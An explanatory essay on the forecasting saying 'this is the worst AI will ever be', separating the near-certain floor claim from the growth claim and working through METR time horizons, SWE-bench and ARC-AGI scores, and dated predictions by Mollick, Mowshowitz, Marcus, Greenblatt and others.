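# "The worst it will ever be": judging AI by its trend instead of its current limitations

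## What the saying claims and who uses it

"This is the worst it will ever be" is a common reply to criticism of artificial intelligence. When someone points out that current systems invent legal citations or miscount letters, the reply is that these errors show AI at its lowest point, because later systems will be better. The saying is a rule of thumb for forecasting: nobody should dismiss AI's risk or impact because of what today's systems fail at. People apply it to small questions, such as whether to try a chatbot on the same task again next month, and to large ones, such as whether governments should prepare for machines that can improve themselves.

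Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, used the saying in *AI #72* (2024) to answer a complaint about the fast-food chain Wendy's, whose order-taking AI needed human help on 14% of orders and could not make the food. He replied that the system handled 86% of orders alone, that Wendy's was using it because it was already better, and that the chain was presumably running old technology. With these three replies he disputed the complaint's description of the present, but he also made a claim about the future: "This is the worst it will ever be".

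### Advice for planning work

The best-known version of the saying is practical advice from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use" is the last of four rules for working with AI in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024). He discussed the rules in an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs. In his notes on the book, the writer Derek Sivers records the same idea as a flat prediction that whatever AI you are using now will turn out to be the worst. Unlike a prediction, which is right only if it comes true, an assumption can be sensible for planning even if it might be false.

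Mollick was thinking partly of startups, and told Stanford Seed that too many of them were betting on the problems of today. He mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, and asked, "Why is that a bet for the future?" A developer whom Mowshowitz cites in *AI #72* had reached a similar view from experience. He had mostly given up fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on his own examples, because by the time he finished, a new model would have made the work obsolete.

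An individual user can follow the rule with little effort. In a 2025 Art of Manliness podcast interview, *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick called it "probably the most accurate thing I said in the book" and suggested trying a failed task again after a month or two. If nothing has changed, the user has lost a few minutes. A company that leaves out a workaround because the next model may not need it takes a bigger risk, since its product has to work this year.

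Which model the user tries also matters. Mollick told listeners to use frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, for hard problems, and warned that an impression formed 12 or 18 months earlier was out of date. Published tests can also use outdated models. Mowshowitz criticised a paper that judged ChatGPT's programming by GPT-3.5 when better models were already available, and compared such findings to medical results in mice.

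Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Mollick's example was GPQA, a set of science questions written so that a search engine is little help. By his account, doctoral students with access to Google scored about 31% outside their own field and about 82% within it. Models scored around 35% until the summer of 2024 and about 85% by the following spring.

A benchmark score is evidence of capability, meaning what a model can do when someone uses it well, but a product built on the model may deliver less. Willison (2025), a programmer's weblog, quotes Mollick's own complaint about GPT-5, an OpenAI release that switched automatically between stronger and weaker models. Unless people paid and knew which version to select, they sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", possibly within a single conversation. Mollick's rule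 is therefore safer as a statement about capability than about what any particular customer will see next.

The advice also reflects a forecast. Mollick's book sketches four futures for AI, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that he thinks AI is unlikely to stay where it is and considers linear or exponential growth most likely. That growth has since weakened some of his other advice. In June 2026, in One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, he wrote that the book was not exactly out of date but came from a world of chatbots, with humans at the centre and AI as the helper. He now describes working with AI that is "sometimes better than you, and sometimes hilariously worse". His second rule had rested on the observation that people were almost certainly better than AI at whatever they did best. The fourth rule gave readers reason to expect that the second would not last.

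Executives make the same point. Analytics Vidhya's *Co-intelligence*, a summary of Mollick's principles, credits Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a similar remark. When someone who sells AI says this, they are also promising that their next product will be better.

### From planning to risk

Mowshowitz has applied this reasoning to danger as well as usefulness. In March 2024 the startup Cognition presented Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin was an agent, a system that lets a model carry out multi-step tasks by itself, and it had its own web browser, code editor and command line. It completed only about one in seven of the tasks on which Cognition reported a score.

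Mowshowitz wrote that month that Devin as it existed could not build its own successor unaided and was not going to cause an extinction. He was afraid to run it on his own computer, but he treated that as a separate problem. He worried more about where the work was leading. Developers were already optimising their strongest models to write code, and were now building agents that could plan and act without a person supervising each step. An agent that could do all of software engineering could also work on better AI, which could then produce better AI still, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement.

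Mowshowitz agreed with a sceptic that full automation of software engineering was at least three to five years away, but added that this was not very many years. His argument depends on that estimate, because if he had expected a capable successor to Devin to take a hundred years, Devin's weaknesses would have been a good reason to worry about other things first.

Mowshowitz applied the same thinking to regulation. In a podcast interview from early 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he praised a White House executive order that made developers report any training run above 10^26 computing operations. That threshold was just above the estimated size of every model existing at the time. Some campaigners had wanted 10^23, which he said would have meant deleting GPT-4, and he thought that would be a serious mistake. He thought rules should apply to the models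 that might actually be dangerous, which were still to come. He admitted in the same interview that progress in useful AI products had "stalled out unexpectedly" in the year after GPT-4, but this did not change his view of where the technology was heading.

Economists often explicitly assume the opposite. *The Curve* (2025) points out that most academic forecasts of AI's economic effects "assume no capabilities growth", and its examples include work by Daron Acemoglu and by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Such a forecast can answer the reasonable question of what AI at a fixed level of ability would do to the economy as firms adopted it, but it misleads readers who take the answer for a prediction of what AI will do. Mowshowitz's criticism in *AI #72* is harsher, since he thinks many economists leave out even what AI can already do.

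Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, has suggested that people disagree sharply about the same AI systems because some treat current capabilities as a floor and others treat them as a ceiling, or close to one. Mowshowitz quoted the remark in September 2025 while defending the expectation of continued progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* similarly distinguishes people who judge by present evidence from people who extend the trend. It attributes the repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness", difficulty grasping how fast a quantity grows when it keeps multiplying.

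McKenzie also said he hears the ceiling camp argue that technology often gets worse. Websites were quick 20 years ago, and now a far more powerful chip struggles to load a page full of advertising and scripts. He considers this a poor reason to expect AI to decline, and he is right about capability, since chips improved the whole time. But the complaint about websites is accurate, and users still have to wait for slow pages even though their chips are faster.

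### The same move with adoption figures

Some writers have extended the saying from what AI can do to how many people use it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, does this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a hospital sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases.

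The AI Futures Project replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious adopters. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code. It concluded, "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be", then made the same prediction about a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

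The saying is weaker for adoption than for capability, because people can stop using AI even if the old models are stored unchanged. Law firms can forbid a tool after an embarrassing case, and users who paid a low introductory price can leave when it rises. Adoption figures also count people who hardly use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a bad measure of importance and will rise quickly anyway. That may well be right, but the rise is a forecast about people's behaviour, and usage could fall instead.

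### The floor claim and the growth claim

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Today's best AI fails at some task X.
2. The best AI available in future will be no worse at X than today's (the floor claim).
3. AI will become good enough at X soon enough to matter for the decision at hand (the growth claim).
4. So the present failure at X is no reason to expect that AI will have little effect.

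Let C(t) be how well the best model available at time t performs X, and let R be the level at which it performs X well enough. The present failure means that C(now) < R. The floor claim is that C(t) ≥ C(now) at every later time t. The growth claim is that C(T) ≥ R, where T is the date that matters for the decision. The growth claim doesn't follow from the floor claim, because if capability never changed, the floor claim would be true but AI would never perform X well enough.

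The floor claim is close to certain because people can keep old AI models when new ones are released. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, which fit in a file that anyone who has it can copy. C(t) is the best result from all available models, so adding a new model cannot lower it. Capability can fall only if people lose the old models, or the computers or permission needed to run them. A company can still withdraw a model from its customers while keeping the weights, so the claim is more certain for the world as a whole than for any one user.

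Some technologies lack this protection. *A Medium Scenario* opens in December 1972, as the last astronauts to walk on the Moon leave its surface. Humanity had gone from no spaceflight to lunar landings in little more than a decade, and it was natural to expect travel to the stars next. But the landings depended on factories, trained crews and a budget, and the ability was lost when those were gone. Stored weights protect AI from that kind of loss, but its progress could still stop after a decade of spectacular gains, as it did in spaceflight.

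The floor claim would still be true if every AI laboratory closed tomorrow, so no conclusion about risk can follow from it. The growth claim can support such a conclusion, but it needs evidence and a date. People who use the saying have very different dates in mind. Mollick suggests checking again in a month or two, Mowshowitz was thinking of three to five years or somewhat more, and the AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Someone could reasonably accept one of these forecasts and reject the others.

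People can easily move from the weak claim to the strong one without noticing. *Worst AI Principle*, a reader's notes on Mollick's book, begins with his rule and then recommends designing work on the assumption that "these specific weaknesses will be solved in the next iteration". The rule doesn't specify which weaknesses will disappear, or when. The notes also recommend keeping human checkpoints and handing over responsibility gradually as models improve, which limits the damage if a weakness persists.

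Good evidence for growth defeats the inference "AI fails at X, so it will not matter", but it does not establish that AI will matter, because X may not have been the main obstacle. For example, even if Wendy's had an order-taking system that never made a mistake, it would still need someone to cook.

A reviewer at Understanding AI made a similar argument in June 2025 after a week with three agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. He found them "slow, clunky" and nowhere near ready for real use. He was sure developers would fix those flaws, but he still did not expect much of the agents. His first prediction has held up reasonably well, at least according to Anthropic, whose *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes its latest models as "a significant step forward" at such work. The second depends on whether people want to hand over these tasks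 at all, which can't be determined from better scores at clicking and typing.

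## How to judge a present failure by its trend

Nobody can check the growth claim until it has a number and a date. For a particular failure, such as chatbots inventing legal citations, a reader can work out both in six steps, each with a common mistake.

1. State the failure as a task that someone can score. "Chatbots make up case law" becomes the share of citations in a ten-page brief that a lawyer cannot find in a legal database. People often name a missing quality instead, such as real understanding. That may be a fair criticism, but it has no score and so no trend to extend.
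2. Test it on the best current model at its best settings. Many complaints describe a free version, or a model that its maker has since replaced.
3. Find a measured series for that kind of task, meaning the scores of successive models on the same test. It is tempting to borrow a series from some other kind of work because it has a better chart.
4. Extrapolate with a range. A single growth rate gives a single date, which looks more certain than it is. A fast rate and a slow one, taken from different periods, show how much the answer depends on the choice.
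5. Name the level at which the decision changes, including how often the AI must succeed. A programmer who checks every line can use an agent that fails half the time, but a payroll office can't. People who skip this step can treat any improvement as decisive, or none.
6. Allow for the trend breaking. Some forecasters treat a fitted curve as a law, and some critics treat the mere possibility of a break as a reason to ignore the curve.

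### A list of things to retry

Mollick offers a practical way to do the first two steps. Willison quotes his July 2024 advice that people and organisations keep an "impossibility list" of things AI can "definitely not do today but which it can almost do", and go through it again with each new model. His example was a satisfying puzzle or mystery, which no AI could write at the time.

The list is more useful if it records the exact prompt and what would count as success, because people's standards drift. It also helps to try each task several times, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Listing only tasks that AI can almost do creates a bias, though. Those tasks will come off the list quickly, and its owner may conclude that every other weakness will soon disappear too. Including a few tasks that AI is nowhere near doing would correct for this.

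People can score some failures that look impossible to score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results describe the present well, but one round of results doesn't show a trend, so a forecast based on it should give a very wide range of dates.

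### GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025

The best-known series for long tasks is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

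where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the probability is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the work is in human hours. The AI itself is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

METR gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

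Suppose a manager had said that month that AI could not do two days of programming, or 16 hours. If GPT-5's horizon is rounded to 2 hours, 16 hours is three doublings away. In general the wait is D × log₂(R/H), where D is the doubling time and R is the level needed. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave doubling times for three periods, and they lead to three different dates:

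| Period | Doubling time | Wait for 16 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 135 days | 405 days | September 2026 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 555 days | February 2027 |
| Longer history | 210 days | 630 days | April 2027 |

Using METR's exact figure for GPT-5 brings each date forward by about a month.

AI probably got there before any of them. In November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at only 2 hours 42 minutes, but AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released the same month. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. By then the manager's objection was more or less out of date.

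A single measurement, such as the February figure, can settle little. Going from GPT-5's horizon to 12 hours in six months implies a doubling every 76 days. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about 38 to 150 days. Doubling every 150 days would be slower than Greenblatt's rate for 2025.

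Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March she thought that forecast was much too low, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours in 15 months takes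 a doubling about every 114 days. Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

### What the time horizon can't tell

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times don't already know the project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours, and it may take someone who wrote the code much less.

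The estimates are least certain for long tasks. As of its January revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. Two months later, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that had cut recent AI models' horizons by up to 20%.

The growth rate has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example above, an error of that size would shift the date for a 16-hour horizon by roughly five to eight months.

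Equal multiples of task length aren't always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A doubling time measured while models were improving within the 2-to-30-minute range would be too optimistic for longer tasks.

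A bigger problem is that most work isn't like METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how agents perform inside the company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Someone whose job resembles those coding tasks would learn little from a chart of results on the other two.

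*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case against applying METR's chart to real work. Naam compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Extending METR's results to September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure would be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a general index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% on them. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a firm that wanted to leave an agent unsupervised.

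### A lost bet on SWE-bench

Choosing a better-defined test doesn't remove all these problems. SWE-bench gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and checks its changes with tests the model can't see. Devin had solved about one in seven problems on this benchmark. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's March 2024 post about Devin predicted that an agent would score at least 80% within six months, and bet a friend on it at even odds.

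The reader lost and paid up, then complained that the test was so broken that winning had probably been impossible. Another commenter explained that some of the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution could still fail. The forecast predicted progress too soon, but it also set a level that perhaps no programmer could have reached.

A later commenter fitted a polynomial curve to the scores and got a date of November 2025. That month Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of problems that people had checked for this kind of fault. The match is impressive but partly luck, since the polynomial would soon have exceeded 100% and the commenter was extrapolating from a test with several versions. The AI 2027 scenario had predicted 85% on the Verified set by mid-2025, when the best agents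 reached about 75%.

Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. So anyone who bets on "80% on SWE-bench" should specify the version.

They should also decide whether passing the tests is enough. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. If that share still held for a model scoring 80%, only about 40% of its attempts would be usable.

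### ARC-AGI-2 and a forecast for 2030

In spring 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a person's general range of abilities, would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The writer's first piece of evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy but on which leading models then scored close to zero.

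The writer made many other arguments. Chatbots still made elementary mistakes, such as saying that an event in 2025 caused one in 2024. Most experts and the best forecasters expected AGI much later, and doubted that larger language models would produce it. Judging by stock prices, investors did not seem to expect it soon either. AI had done little for productivity, could not yet replace translators, and had disappointed in robotics. Some of the people predicting AGI had also made similar predictions before and been wrong. In the comments, the writer added that a theory of sudden future progress is compatible with any level of present performance, and that people had made the same argument before ChatGPT existed. That is a serious objection to the heuristic when someone uses it without saying when the progress will come.

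The writer's claim that progress was slow, which drew on ARC-AGI-2, now looks much weaker. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). The writer had said in advance that even 100% would prove only progress towards AGI, not AGI itself, so the forecast for 2030 could still come true. But it now has less evidence to support it.

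The jump would have been hard to predict from earlier scores. One commenter pointed out that scores had gone from 0.8% to 4% in about a year, but rightly called a forecast from so few points "a cursed endeavor". A straight line through those two scores adds 3.2 percentage points a year and reaches 95.8% around 2054. Multiplying by five each year gets there in spring 2027, but gives an impossible score of nearly 500% a year later. Extending the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is more sensible because it produces an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. From the same two scores it gives early 2029, which was still more than two years too late.

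Another problem with percentages is that they can show which of two models is better but not by how much, and fitting a curve to them doesn't fix this. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. A model may suddenly solve half the puzzles after learning one missing skill, while the last few points may take years or depend on faulty questions.

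Scores on the next version of the test rose even faster. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments but frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

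Higher scores exist, but they come from a different setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced 99.9% for that earlier model. MindStudio notes that OpenAI used an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and compared the result with older models that had no such help. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than without it. The adapted score is a fair measure of the model's best performance, but it doesn't belong on the same trend line as the March results.

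ARC Prize has cautioned that a full score on its benchmark does not prove general intelligence. The research group Epoch AI ran the nearest thing to a direct check, giving six models real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index. Benchmarks tend to contain work that is easy to specify and mark, whereas an employee also has to find out what the client wanted and notice when the instructions are wrong.

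### What a possible break does to the forecast

Every trend above could stop, and a forecast should say how likely that is. Let q be the chance that the trend breaks before the date that matters. Then

P(level reached) = (1 − q) × P(reached if the trend holds) + q × P(reached if it breaks)

Because trends sometimes end, it can be reasonable to halve a forecast based on one, but not to discard it. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching some level by 2029 if the trend holds. If the trend has an even chance of breaking, and AI could not reach the level after a break, the forecast falls to 30%. If a break would only slow progress and leave a 20% chance, the forecast is 40%. A critic could lower it to 3% only by being 95% sure of a break that rules the level out.

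Progress can also be faster than the trend predicts. One group of researchers measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, suggests that this model's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

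Greenblatt's August 2025 revision is a good example of adjusting a forecast by a sensible amount. Progress that year had been fast, but not as fast as he had thought possible. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, but lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. These odds already allow for a slowdown, so a reader who lowered them further for that reason would be counting it twice.

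Whether a 15% probability is enough to act on depends on the costs. If preparing costs c and would prevent a loss L, it is worth doing when the probability is greater than c/L. A firm that could avoid a $1 million loss by spending $50,000 should prepare at any probability above 5%. Greenblatt's revision would change the decision only for someone whose preparations cost between 15% and 25% of the loss. For governments facing a very large loss, even modest odds of early automation can justify work now, provided that the work would help. But an unlimited L would justify any expense, so anyone making this argument should estimate the loss as well as the probability.

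## Whether progress will continue

Most disagreement about these forecasts concerns q, the chance that the trend breaks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks q is high. He explained why in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), published almost nine months before ChatGPT appeared.

His target was scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more data and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as training grows. For computing power the relation is roughly

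L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where L is the error, C is the computing power that goes into training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws.

Marcus objected that better word prediction might not bring comprehension, and that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever". He compared them to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which held for decades before arguably slowing. He was right on both counts. Nobody can tell from the formula how small L must be before a model can write a sound legal brief, and it may not hold for values of C that nobody has tried.

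Marcus's evidence that the trend was already ending was weaker. Models larger than GPT-3 had faltered on measures such as truthfulness and common sense. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program that manipulated explicit symbols beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1. Marcus wanted hybrids of the two approaches. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, a narrower claim than its title suggests.

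### The argument over GPT-5

Many people took the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 as proof that Marcus had been right. In *GPT-5 hot take*, written that day, he saw good progress on many fronts but no giant leap. Four weeks later he argued in a New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, that scaling had "lost steam", that AGI by 2027 now looked remote, and that governments should rethink policies that rested on inflated expectations. He again called scaling laws "hypotheses based on historical trends".

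*What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, gives a reason progress might slow. GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their gains to pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. When larger pretraining runs began to bring less improvement, companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared post-training to tuning cars instead of building more powerful ones. He expected it to produce better products, but no more large leaps.

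Mowshowitz replied in September 2025, first arguing that GPT-5 was on trend. Critics had compared it with rival models a few months old, but they remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives figures for a fairer comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. New Scientist had pointed to MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86% and GPT-5 only a few points more. But after GPT-4 only 14 points were left to gain, so a second 42-point rise was impossible.

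Obsolete concedes a relative slowdown on METR's measure, since the time horizon grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The concession is unnecessary because the first interval lasted 34 months and the second 29, so the doubling time fell slightly, from about 6.7 months to 6.1.

Mowshowitz argued that frequent releases had hidden the size of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI put out only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Before GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its competitors released strong models too, so a regular user saw only the last small step. The name "GPT-5" also raised expectations. OpenAI could have given it to o3 a few months earlier, or saved it for a stronger reasoning model it had not yet released.

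GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling, because OpenAI had designed it to be cheap to run. Mowshowitz's August 2025 post *GPT-5* quotes Altman as saying that the company could have made another giant model but would have lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted it. This partly supports Marcus, and Mowshowitz accepted that progress from making models bigger had slowed relative to other methods because of the cost.

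Finally, he said that forecasters of progress allow for methods nobody has found yet, rather than assuming that laboratories will persist with an approach that has stopped working. He quoted Mollick's example of computer chips, whose density grew exponentially for 60 years through a series of new approaches, each taking over as an old one reached its limits.

### What would count against the growth claim

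The claim that AI will keep improving can become untestable if a forecaster assumes that some unnamed method will replace each one that fails, because then no year of bad results would count against it. The forecaster can avoid this by predicting what AI will do by a certain date and leaving the method open.

At the slowest of Greenblatt's doubling times, 210 days, the time horizon should grow about 3.3-fold in a year and 11-fold in two. If the time horizon of the best models from all companies failed to double even once in a year, on tests hard enough to measure further progress and while spending on AI kept rising, that would be good evidence of a plateau. A second such year would be very hard to explain any other way. If progress stopped for lack of money, however, we would learn little about whether the methods had reached their limit. One disappointing release should not count for much,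 since a single company can have a bad year.

GPT-5's successors passed this test. At the slow rate, the horizon would have reached about seven and a half hours by August 2026, and METR's estimates had exceeded that by February.

People who believe AI has a fundamental limit should also commit in advance to something it will never do, as the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), which he wrote a week before joining Anthropic. Until about 2021 he considered language models fun toys. He was sure that training a model to predict the next word could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, but models now produce much longer ones. The claim that a model can't do better than its training data has already failed as such a test, because researchers have trained chess models on weak players' games and seen them play at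 a higher level.

Carlini expects something to stop the exponential growth of language models, but he has no idea what. He knows of no law that limits them the way physics prevents a hot air balloon from reaching the Moon. In March 2025 he therefore thought that AI might outperform experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways for the next five. The second possibility allowed for another year or two of exponential growth before a plateau, so the progress since then has not ruled it out.

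He also set a test for his optimistic scenario. He would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

### The record since GPT-5

Newport's prediction that there would be no more large leaps was wrong. Time horizons have grown longer, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from near zero to more than 95% in about a year and a half.

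George Hotz, a programmer who develops the machine-learning software tinygrad, has admitted to a similar mistake. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (30 November 2026), he says that several model releases earlier he had expected AI's S-curves to top out. An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He had reasoned that mediocre training data must produce a mediocre model, and he now writes, "In retrospect, that was dumb". He says developers could improve the environments in which models practise tasks, and he thinks there is a lot of room left because human brains learn from so little data.

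His evidence is personal experience. He found that GPT-6.2 Astra often wrote better short blocks of code than he would have, and that a Gemini model beat him at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. A computer can check the results of both tasks, so they provide little evidence about work that can't be clearly graded.

Marcus's predictions about that kind of reliability have been more accurate. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025), he reviewed seven forecasts he had made about GPT-4 at Christmas 2022, including continued hallucinations, stupid errors and unreliable reasoning. He judged that nearly all of them still applied to every later model. He accepted that models had become more useful but thought the core problems remained. A year later, the best models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects from an employee.

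In the same essay he warned against assuming that every ability grows exponentially. He described unpublished results from the AI researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah, in which progress was roughly exponential on a mathematics test, seemed to have tailed off on SWE-bench, and was slower and more linear on a test of privacy and understanding other people's minds. The SWE-bench result may only mean that scores were getting close to the maximum. But his warning is still a good reason not to use progress in mathematics to predict how AI will handle confidential information.

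Marcus also takes the models' reliance on calculators and other software as a sign that language models are only part of the answer. He may be right, and this matters for research strategy, but a translator worried about losing work has less reason to care whether the system that replaces her is a pure language model.

### Forecasts that overshot

People who expect fast progress have been wrong too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and almost all of it within twelve. After six months, Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that went into production. Mowshowitz had said in March that he would bet against Amodei, and later criticised himself for not being sceptical enough. He thought Amodei had mainly misjudged how quickly programmers would change their habits,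 but that the models weren't ready either.

Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Marcus noted in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's advice was badly wrong as a forecast of employment.

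People who use the heuristic tend to remember the other side's mistakes, and the way people phrase predictions makes this worse. A claim that AI will never do X can only be settled by being proved wrong, so every settled claim of this kind is a failure, even if most such claims are true. A claim that AI will do X by June fails if June passes without it happening, but few people write articles about missed deadlines.

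A fairer record would include only forecasts with dates, collected before anyone knew the outcome. It would also include Marcus's successes, such as his writing that AGI by 2027 looked remote, which seems right with less than a month of 2026 left.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI can keep improving without accelerating its own development, but the forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on recursive self-improvement. Ramez Naam doubts that this process will run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

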